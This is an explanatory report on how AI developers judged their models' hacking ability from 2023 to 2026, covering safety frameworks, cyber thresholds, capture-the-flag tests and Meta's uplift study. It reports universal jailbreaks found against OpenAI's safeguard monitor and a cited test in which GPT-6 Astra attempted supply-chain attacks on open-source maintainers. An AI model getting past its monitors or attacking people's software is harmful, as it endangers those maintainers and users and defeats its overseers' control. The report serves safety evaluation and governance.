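# What AI developers have concluded about their models' hacking ability, 2023 to 2026

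## How developers report hacking ability

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish, alongside their major releases, their own assessments of how well each model can break into computer systems. In March 2023, OpenAI judged in its *GPT-4 System Card* that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting its flaws or moving through its network. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its highest danger level, in *Path to Astra* because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

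### System cards and safety frameworks

Verdicts like these depend on two documents, the system card and the safety framework. Developers publish a system card (some say "model card") with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, which sets out in advance the levels of capability the developer regards as dangerous, called thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires. The system card applies that policy to one model. Without a framework, a score of 80% on a hacking test would not commit the developer to any action.

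METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published frameworks, including those of Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework.

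Developers revise these policies often, so a verdict applies only under the version in force when the developer reached it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, up to 3.4. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 while deciding how to classify Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Developers also report their results differently. OpenAI puts its cyber results in the system card. Google DeepMind gives full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Anthropic publishes risk reports as well as system cards, and METR, an outside organisation, has reviewed parts of several. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) concludes from third-party testing that the model remained less able than a human professional to carry out a whole attack.

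### How an attack proceeds

An attack on an organisation's network is a sequence of steps, each of which makes the next possible. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to write out the kill chain before they judge what a model adds to it. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

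A furniture shop might have a public website, an office network behind it and a server that holds customers' payment records. An attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means learning what software the website runs and who works at the shop. The next stage is entry, perhaps through a flaw in the website or with a password that an employee typed into a fake login page. This foothold usually gives the attacker few rights, only those of the website program or the employee. Privilege escalation means gaining wider rights, ideally an administrator's. Lateral movement means going from the first machine to others, often with passwords found on it. Finally, the attacker reaches the objective, which might be to copy the payment records or to lock them and demand a ransom. The attacker has to avoid notice throughout.

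Failure at any step can stop the whole attack, so a model that excels at one step may still be unable to carry out an intrusion, and help with an easy step changes little. The Forum advises looking for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back most, and asking whether the model makes those steps easier.

Suppose the shop's website lets customers upload a photograph of a damaged chair. The upload program checks that the file name has a picture's extension, but not what the file contains, and the server will run any commands in the file. That mistake is a vulnerability. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Here, it would be a file that gives the attacker control of the web server once uploaded. Writing an exploit can be hard even when the vulnerability is known. The outside experts OpenAI hired to test GPT-4 found that it could explain some vulnerabilities,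 if the source code was short enough, but was poor at building exploits for them.

The mistake is a zero-day as long as the people who maintain the upload program do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Once somebody discloses it, it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. An N-day is still dangerous because, although the maintainers may have released a patch, shops that have not installed it remain vulnerable, and attackers can study the patch to find the mistake.

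A hardened target is a system with current patches and active protections. A hardened version of the shop would have installed the patch, run the upload program in a sandbox, which keeps it from reaching the rest of the machine, and set up software that raises an alarm at unusual commands. An attacker would then probably need a new flaw, perhaps several used in a row, and some stealth. How much protection makes a target "hardened" is not well settled. Several developers use the word or a similar one in their thresholds, but the Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

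### From test to verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a good example of the reasoning from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical.

The reasoning starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that the attackers had needed to find advanced exploits, run an attack from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden.

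OpenAI tested exploitation with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the model breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. It tested whole attacks with a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines on which the model must complete a chain of steps. In one of the range's fifteen scenarios, the model has to reach a machine with a failed print job, find sensitive information in the job, and use it to move to another machine. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public collection of real vulnerabilities in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 tasks, telling the model only the general goal and withholding the applications' source code.

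Test results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing effort that testers give the model to bring out its full ability. For the CTFs, OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common attack tools and ran each challenge sixteen times. Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model when it gave up or asked for hints. Refusals also distort results, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to elicit the ability.

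GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the CTFs, and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. It improved much more on the cyber range, where it completed twelve scenarios and the older model completed eight. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of sixteen tries. One of the three scenarios GPT-5.3-Codex failed required it to get past software watching for intruders.

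OpenAI compares such scores with indicative thresholds, which it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it tested with CVE-Bench. The margin on that test looks small, since with 34 tasks run three times each, a gap of three percentage points is about three runs out of 102. The cyber range results are much stronger evidence of a change between the two models.

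Passing all three tests did not establish that the model was High, because OpenAI regards them as necessary but not sufficient. According to the card, CTFs examine isolated skills along scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range has no defenders and less clutter than a network in real use. Irregular also tried the model on a harder set of multi-stage scenarios, and it solved none of them. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, and decided to treat the model as High.

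Under the framework, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as expert testing. It weighs all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests, so a score alone does not determine its finding. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation, overseen by a committee of the board. Outside testers contribute evidence, but OpenAI, which wants to release the model, makes the decision.

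OpenAI can release a model with a High verdict only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, which requires a second report and a second judgement. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran an automated monitor over its conversations, tracked suspicious accounts, and opened a trusted access scheme in which defenders who prove their identity keep abilities that other users may lose. It then paid people to attack the monitor. In 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that got forbidden material past the monitor on all six test requests. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. The Safety Advisory Group still found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's main grounds were that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that account monitoring could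 catch the people who use them, though the Institute's ten-hour result casts doubt on the first. The company announced the model on 5 February 2026.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"This model is dangerous in cybersecurity" can mean that the model can do a hacking task, that it helps a person do one, that attackers use it, or that serious harm results. Each claim needs different evidence, and a developer can be right about one and wrong about another.

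CTFs and cyber ranges give evidence of what a model can do, as do the expert tests that OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system kernel. They were not allowed to offer it any ideas, because the aim was to see what it could do alone.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools otherwise available. A controlled trial measures this directly by giving some people the model and others search engines and ordinary software. A model's own ability is a poor stand-in for uplift. A model may solve a challenge that a free scanning program solves just as well, in which case it adds nothing. It may also be unable to finish any attack by itself and yet save a skilled intruder weeks of tedious work. The Forum reports that almost all developers' thresholds concern help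 to human attackers, but CTFs, cyber ranges and task benchmarks measure a model working by itself. The conclusions in system cards therefore often depend on an untested inference from a model's scores to how much it would help an attacker.

Models' hacking ability certainly rose a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but the verdicts from those years are hard to compare because the developers used different standards. OpenAI judged GPT-4 by its uplift over existing tools, and Astra by what it could do unaided. xAI compared Grok 4 with a human professional.

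Evidence that attackers use a model comes mostly from threat intelligence reports, in which developers describe the misuse they have found. Such use does not prove that the model makes attackers more capable, since a criminal may use a chatbot merely because it is convenient. It also does not prove that the model poses the kind of danger the frameworks address. OpenAI distinguishes everyday abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, from the sustained campaigns that its thresholds concern in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. A developer could find thousands of cases of everyday abuse and have no reason to change its assessment of the model.

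Besides the model, serious harm depends on who the attackers are and what they want, whether their targets have installed patches, and whether defenders have already used similar models to find the same flaws. Test scores don't measure these other factors. In February 2026 the Forum still considered it an open question how to infer risk from test performance.

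## How safety frameworks define dangerous cyber capability

A developer's conclusion about whether a model has dangerous cyber capability depends as much on the wording of the threshold as on the test results. Some revisions since 2023 have changed cyber thresholds enough that the same model could fall below one version and above the next.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded cyber risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model rated Low gave attackers meaningful help only with non-programming work, such as translation. A model rated Medium made skilled attackers more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed, at tasks like turning a known exploit into an attack or moving through a network.

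A model could reach High in either of two ways. The first was to find flaws in hardened targets and develop proofs of concept for "high-value exploits" without human intervention. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates an exploit but may need more work before an attacker can rely on it. OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was breaking into an iPhone without the owner clicking anything. The second way was to carry out a whole cyber operation by itself after a person had given it a detailed strategy.

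Critical also had two alternative conditions. The first was that a model could produce working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects", again without human intervention. The second was that it could devise a novel attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. For whole attacks, High and Critical therefore differed mainly in whether the model planned the attack itself.

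In the second version of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its actual procedures. The 2023 levels described risk, and OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower. Since 2025, High and Critical have described capability alone, so OpenAI can release a model that is still rated High after safeguards are added. For Critical models, it also requires safeguards during development, and it committed to halting development until it had specified those safeguards.

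Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing this: automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating both the search for "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and their exploitation. This sets a much lower threshold for exploits than the 2023 wording did. Suppose a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in the software that small accounting firms use, but makes no progress on an up-to-date iPhone. Its exploits fall short of High under the 2023 wording because the targets are not hardened, but they could qualify under the 2025 wording because criminals could use them. A model that finds such flaws but cannot write exploits for them falls short under both versions.

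Tests of the model alone cannot show whether it removes a bottleneck, since that also depends on what was holding attackers back.

OpenAI also relaxed the Critical threshold, changing "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Taken literally, the older condition was nearly impossible to meet, because a model would have fallen short if even one program withstood it. OpenAI left the condition about novel strategies unchanged. Its explanation of the danger still refers to exploits "for all software", apparently left over from the first version.

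"Automating" is the most awkward word in the High threshold. Read strictly, it excludes a model that makes experienced hackers ten times faster but cannot complete an attack alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 version, expressed moderate worry about the new thresholds, especially the one for cyber. But OpenAI introduces its two ways of removing bottlenecks with the word "including", so other ways might also count. In December 2025 OpenAI described High models as those that can write working zero-day exploits for attacking well-defended systems remotely, or can "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions. By that description, helping human attackers is enough. The description is stricter on exploits than the framework, whose exploit condition mentions neither zero-days nor well-defended systems.

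In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It has three cyber tiers. Tier 1 covers help no better than public resources, along with some technical help in using known attack methods. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold and adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

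The legal document, though, extends to single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. One description of a capability seems unlikely to mark the point at which both become a serious risk. A model somewhat below High could presumably contribute to a $1 billion attack even if it couldn't contribute to one a hundred times as costly.

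In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when it had early evidence that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical, citing the same two conditions as in the April 2025 framework.

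### Google's move from attacks to expected harm

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, defined two cyber thresholds by describing particular attacks. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks (those aimed at whoever happens to be vulnerable) on organisations with weak security. It reached the enablement level if it could let an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one that disrupts national infrastructure.

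Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, kept the autonomy level but replaced the level involving an amateur with one based on the resources an attack requires. A model reached this new level if its help reduced the resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has only one level, which a model reaches by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses the same wording.

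Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model cut the cost of attacking a power grid from $10 million to $1 million, it would meet the February 2025 threshold whether or not anyone wanted to attack a grid. Under the current threshold, Google would have to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how bad they would be. If the annual chance of a $50 billion blackout rose from 1% to 2%, the additional expected harm would be $500 million a year. Google gives no figure for "severe", and the word could apply to either the blackout or the $500 million, so readers can't tell whether this model would meet the current threshold.

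The current definition is closer to what matters, since cheaper attacks do damage only if someone launches them. But it is much harder for an outsider to check than a tenfold fall in cost, which an experiment could at least estimate.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for biological and similar weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not for cyber. For cyber, the only threshold below the Critical Capability Level is the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly lower so that a model does not pass the critical level unnoticed between assessments. Google may move the alert threshold if a model reaches it but Google judges the model still far from the critical level.

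For cyber, version 3.1 did change the recommended protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards. Google now recommends security against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. It acknowledges that states might also want such a model, but argues that even costlier security isn't warranted, given automated defence and society's ability to adapt.

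### Anthropic, Meta and other developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a formal threshold for biological weapons, but no version through the 3.x series of 2026 sets one for cyber. From October 2024, the policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models, record notable results, and consider limiting access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It did not promise specific safeguards once a model reached a specific level.

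The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of members' thresholds includes Anthropic's description of cyber operations, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic's examples include discovering chains of zero-day exploits and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. The comparison makes Anthropic's policy look more like OpenAI's than it was, because OpenAI requires safeguards for any model that fits its description of High, while Anthropic's policy called for further study of a model that fit its description.

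Anthropic covers cyber risk more formally in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written for California and EU law. The framework treats cyber offence as one of the catastrophic risks Anthropic must assess, and it sorts models' capabilities into tiers.

Meta defined danger by outcomes. The Forum gives the three that stood in Meta's framework in January 2026, before Meta issued a successor:

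- Cyber 1 is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice, for example one that is fully patched and requires a second proof of identity at login.
- Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software, before defenders can find and patch them.
- Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from scams conducted at scale, which other developers' cyber thresholds leave out.

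Meta then considered how much a model contributed to such an outcome. It classed the risk as critical if the model would uniquely enable the outcome, and high if the model would help significantly without making it possible. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that made an outcome possible would not meet the critical standard if another available tool could do the same.

Amazon and Microsoft define dangerous capability partly by the skill of the attacker. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives material help that lets a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Of Microsoft's four levels, High covers meaningfully helping people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. Critical covers helping low-skilled people exploit major vulnerabilities and helping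 well-resourced experts use novel strategies against hardened targets.

### How much the developers agree

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported an "emerging consensus" on two cyber thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an end-to-end attack without human intervention. The Forum reasoned that human operators' skill and availability limit the attacks they direct, while an autonomous system could work continuously against many targets at once.

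The members' own wording only partly supports this. Microsoft's thresholds clearly concern people with little expertise, and Amazon's concerns somebody a little more skilled. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, Meta's outcomes and Google's current level do not mention the attacker's skill. OpenAI and Meta explicitly mention full automation, but Google does not. The wording better supports the Forum's observation that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Of the six companies it compares, only Google omits newly discovered vulnerabilities from its threshold.

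The Forum notes that developers describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each decides for itself how much that is. It also notes that few thresholds cover expert, well-resourced groups, which may gain less from a model but can do the most damage. It leaves open whether a small amount of help to thousands of novices should count the same as a large amount of help to one group planning a large attack.

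The Forum's members also disagree on how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of test, and suggests watching for models that are significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware or escalating privileges.

### Borderline cases

Astra's browser test was a borderline case of attacking a "hardened" target. Socket, a security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra took 29 hours to get its first working exploit. Investigators then found that the build under test lacked some of the released product's protections, so strictly the target was not hardened. Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours, which showed that it could exploit the hardened version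 of this browser.

Networks are harder to classify than browsers because they have no official release to compare with. A company may have installed every patch and bought intrusion-detection software, yet have nobody watching the alarms at night. Its network would count as protected under Meta's examples, which are patches and a second login step, but might or might not meet OpenAI's standard of "reasonably hardened".

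A model that automates whole attacks, but only on networks with old software and weak passwords, would have crossed Google DeepMind's autonomy level in 2024, which described almost exactly this case. It would not reach Meta's Cyber 1. It would fail the end-to-end operations condition of OpenAI's High threshold, but might still qualify if it finds and exploits vulnerabilities that criminals can use. There is a reasonable case for counting it, because if criminals' time is what limits attacks on small clinics, a model that attacks a thousand clinics at once removes a bottleneck, however poor their defences. Google would now have to add up the likely damage, which again raises the Forum's question about many small harms.

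A model that breaks one hardened browser but fails on the others falls short of OpenAI's Critical condition on exploits, which requires success in many systems. It might still achieve Meta's Cyber 2, since a single popular program could be enough if the exploits are reliable and ready before the patches.

OpenAI based its finding about Astra largely on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. The model also discovered two zero-days while attacking V8, a program that runs websites' code inside a browser. Extending these results to "many" systems requires an inference, which is fairly good for ordinary commercial software, since most of it is less carefully defended than a leading browser. The inference is weaker for specialised industrial equipment, whose code is rarely public and may work quite differently.

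"Critical systems" could mean software that a great deal depends on, or systems whose failure would directly endanger people. Browsers and operating systems fit the first meaning, because hospitals and power companies run them, but not the second. OpenAI mentions military and industrial systems when explaining the threshold, which suggests the second meaning, but its evidence for Astra fits the first.

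An "end-to-end" attack has no agreed starting point. Astra's operating system exploit achieved only privilege escalation, so an attacker would already need an account on the machine. The result is therefore evidence about exploits, not whole attacks. It is less clear how to classify an attack in which a criminal buys a stolen password and leaves everything after the login to a model. The model carries out most of that attack but not the entry, which is the hardest step for some targets. The Forum describes the threshold inconsistently, in one place as executing end-to-end attacks and in another as automating "portions or the entirety" of them. The second wording would include models far less capable than Astra.

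OpenAI's Critical threshold assumes that someone supplies a goal, so "without human intervention" must allow a person to choose the target. A reasonable test for any other help is whether the person contributes knowledge that an attacker might lack. Restarting a model that has given up requires no such knowledge, and a short script could do it, but telling the model which file contains the flaw may be the most valuable step in the attack. OpenAI's rule that its specialists could not offer Astra ideas is consistent with this test, though the framework does not state the test explicitly.

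### Ability, help, cost and harm

The thresholds measure different things, and few of them specify both an attacker and a target.

| Threshold | What it measures | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Ability to automate attacks, and its effect on bottlenecks | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened", for whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Ability without human intervention | Not specified | Hardened, and for exploits also critical |
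| Google DeepMind, autonomy (2024) | Ability to automate attacks | Not specified | Weakly protected organisations |
| Google DeepMind, uplift (February 2025) | Cost of an attack | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google, uplift (since September 2025) | Expected harm | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 (January 2026) | Outcome of an attack | Not specified | Well-protected networks and popular software |
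| Amazon (January 2026) | Help to an attacker | Moderately skilled | Software with undiscovered flaws |
| Microsoft, High (January 2026) | Help to an attacker | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure |

Ability is the easiest of these to test, because the developer needs only the model and a target. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds a practical compromise between estimates of risk, which are more direct but too uncertain to apply reliably, and the computing power used in training, which is simple to measure but only loosely related to danger. Thresholds based on outcomes, like Meta's, connect a model to real damage, provided the developer can construct a realistic version of the scenario.

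The measures can also rate the same model differently. A model that writes excellent exploits for a program nobody uses has great ability but causes little harm. Convincing scam messages in forty languages could do a great deal of harm, even if the model that wrote them may be unable to exploit software. Meta's Cyber 3 would cover the scams, but OpenAI's High threshold would not.

Developers use different baselines to judge help, cost and harm. Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research and tools. Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. OpenAI tracks only dangers that people could not bring about with the tools of 2021 or so. If a rival publicly releases an equally capable model, a new Amazon model may stay below Amazon's threshold because it adds nothing to what is already available. A Google model would still cross Google's threshold, though Google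 may consider the rival's model when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

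## "No meaningful uplift": the verdicts of 2023 to mid-2024

Between March 2023 and August 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta published cyber results for their leading models, and none concluded that its model made attackers much more dangerous. The evidence ranged from the opinions of outside experts to a set of 172 scored challenges. Only Meta measured how well people attacked with and without its model.

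### GPT-4 and the first Gemini models

OpenAI relied on expert opinion for its verdict on GPT-4. From August 2022 it recruited more than fifty outside specialists in fields from chemistry to law. The cybersecurity specialists tested the model on finding flaws, exploiting them, and social engineering (tricking people into giving an attacker access). OpenAI published their findings but not the number of tasks or the share the model solved.

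The experts did find uses for GPT-4. Given background on a target, it drafted realistic phishing emails, and one expert used it to write to the employees of a particular company. OpenAI thought it could also speed up reading through logs and summarising data collected in an attack. But the model invented facts, struggled to list suitable targets, and could take in only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI judged it less effective than existing tools at complex work such as finding new vulnerabilities, but said it continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps of a successful cyberattack". OpenAI did not measure this effect, which is a form of uplift.

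The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, separately tested early versions of GPT-4 on tasks that included phishing a particular person and hiding its traces on a server. It found the model ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own. The Center could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have access to the released version, which could process more text at once and was better at solving problems.

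Google gave its first Gemini models CTFs and a Bash shell, the standard program for typing commands on Linux. *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the models, says the strongest versions solved various entry-level challenges, but every version struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. The report describes the CTF results without giving figures, and they cover only what the models could do alone. Google also tested whether the models could spot security patches and vulnerabilities in the source code of functions.

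### Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic set a numerical threshold for judging whether Claude 3, released in March 2024, had reached ASL-3, the AI Safety Level at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The *Claude 3 Model Card* describes tests covering six classes of expert-level vulnerability discovery and exploit writing. The model had to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two of the classes. Anthropic's security researchers also had to see a professional's intuition in the records of those attempts.

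Anthropic tested Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, in a version that refused less often, and improved its elicitation over several rounds. Opus scored 30% on one vulnerability discovery task. This was above 20%, so by score alone the model was apparently halfway to the threshold. The experts discounted the result because Opus had needed substantial hints and the task assumed the attacker had already reached the difficult last step.

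Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tests. It tried one generic exploit after another and misread code that the testers had written to mislead a beginner. With detailed hints about the structure of the exploit, it often produced a script "only a few corrections away from working". Anthropic found "no indicators of catastrophic risk" and classified the model as ASL-2 rather than ASL-3.

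This verdict is compatible with a good deal of uplift. An expert who could supply the hints might save time with Opus even if Anthropic was right that the model posed no catastrophic risk. Anthropic compared people using Claude 3 with people using Google for biology, but reported no such comparison for hacking.

Claude 3 was also given five tasks meant to show whether it could survive without human help, some of which involved hacking. One was to steal users' access keys from a copy of Anthropic's service by exploiting a basic flaw. Another was to write a worm, a program that could copy itself from one undefended computer to another. The model failed at least three of the five tasks.

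For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, Anthropic again used CTFs that required discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. It set "thresholds of concern" somewhat below ASL-3 and planned to convene a council of experts if the model exceeded them. Because the model refused some requests, Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers, and warned that the results might still understate the model's ability. The UK government's AI Safety Institute also tested a nearly final version. Anthropic found the model more capable than Opus in the areas relevant to risk, but within the thresholds, and kept it at ASL-2. Anthropic did not publish the scores or the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to exceeding them.

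### GPT-4o

OpenAI was much more specific about GPT-4o. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published in August, describes 172 CTFs from high-school, collegiate and professional competitions. They covered attacks on web applications, attacks on programs running on remote machines, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The model worked in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to thirty rounds of tool use per attempt.

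GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school hacking challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. There were only 172 challenges in total, so that 1% is at most two challenges, and the difference between the collegiate and professional results is too small to be meaningful. The model usually began with a reasonable strategy and could correct errors in its code. It failed because it stuck with a strategy that wasn't working, missed a key insight, or executed its plan badly. Sometimes it printed a large file that filled its context window, which testers could have prevented by giving it tools that shorten long output.

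The Safety Advisory Group recommended a Low rating for cybersecurity. A Medium model would make skilled attackers more productive, and CTFs cannot show whether GPT-4o did so because no skilled attacker took part. The scores are therefore good evidence against a High rating but rather weak evidence for choosing Low over Medium. METR ran GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and other computer work, and found no significant increase in capability over GPT-4, which offered some reassurance.

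### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with weights that anyone could download. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) described how Meta tested the largest version (405 billion parameters) without safeguards.

Meta simulated a ransomware attack to test whether the model could carry one out on its own. The model controlled a Kali Linux machine and had a hundred turns to attack a Windows server. To make the start easy, Meta gave the model five leaked passwords, one of which belonged to an account on the server, and protected a second account with "Password123!". Across 23 runs, the model was good at mapping the network and finding open services, but all its attempts to execute exploits failed. None of the four models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, completed any action that Meta rated high-risk. Meta judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks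 to be low.

On small artificial programs with planted flaws, Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 22%, which Meta called incremental progress. In its general report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta concluded that Llama 3 was no better than common tools without a language model at identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Meta also tested phishing, with another AI model playing the victim. Human graders gave Llama's persuasion an average of 2.62 on a five-point scale, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Meta concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than the models already available.

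### Counterfactual uplift and Meta's study of volunteers

Uplift is sometimes called counterfactual because it compares what an attacker achieves with the model to what the same attacker would have achieved without it. If a beginner completes two stages of an attack with a chatbot and would have completed only one with a search engine, the uplift is one stage. If the beginner could have completed both with the search engine, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's advice was good.

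An uplift result depends on what people can use when they work without the model. Meta compared Llama with other AI models when it assessed phishing, so its verdict could show only that Llama added little to what those models already offered. If every developer used its rivals' models as the baseline, all the models could improve together without any developer reporting uplift.

Nobody can observe the same attack both with and without the model, so Meta had the same people attack two similar targets, one with the model and one without. The participants were 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Even the novices were used to a Linux terminal, so they had more technical skill than most of the public.

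Each participant had an hour to take over one machine using a search engine, then an hour to take over a second using a search engine and Llama 3.1. Both machines came from Hack The Box, a training service that classes them as easy. Meta randomised which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty would not favour either condition. Participants used the model through a chat window, copied its suggestions across by hand, and were not told how much to rely on it.

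Meta divided the attack into four phases: scanning the machine, identifying a way in, getting in, and gaining full control. It recorded how many phases each person completed and how long each phase took. A reviewer checked people's reports against records of the commands they had typed.

The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. They were an average of 9 minutes and 12 seconds faster with the model on phases they reached in both hours. None of them gained full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model but were 1 minute and 44 seconds faster on comparable phases.

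Neither difference in completion was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for the novices and 0.75 for the experts). If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time.

How much we can learn from this result depends on the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Meta acknowledged that the study was smaller than it wanted and could detect only large effects. We can roughly estimate how large. Meta used a log-rank test, which compares the rates at which two groups complete something. Its precision depends mainly on the total number of completions, *d*. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is about 2/√*d*. The novices completed 71 phases in all, so the standard error is about 0.24.

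With that much error, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model nearly doubled the rate at which novices completed phases. If the true improvement was 25%, roughly what Meta observed, the study had about a 15% chance of finding it statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a completion rate about a fifth lower with the model to one about twice as high. These figures are approximate because the formula treats the phases as independent, even though each person contributed several.

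So the study found no uplift, but it did not rule it out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* blurs this difference by calling the uplift "insignificant", which most readers will take to mean small. Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in their main text, but they correctly write in their appendix that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about its cause. The data do make it unlikely that Llama 3.1 made novices several times more effective within an hour.

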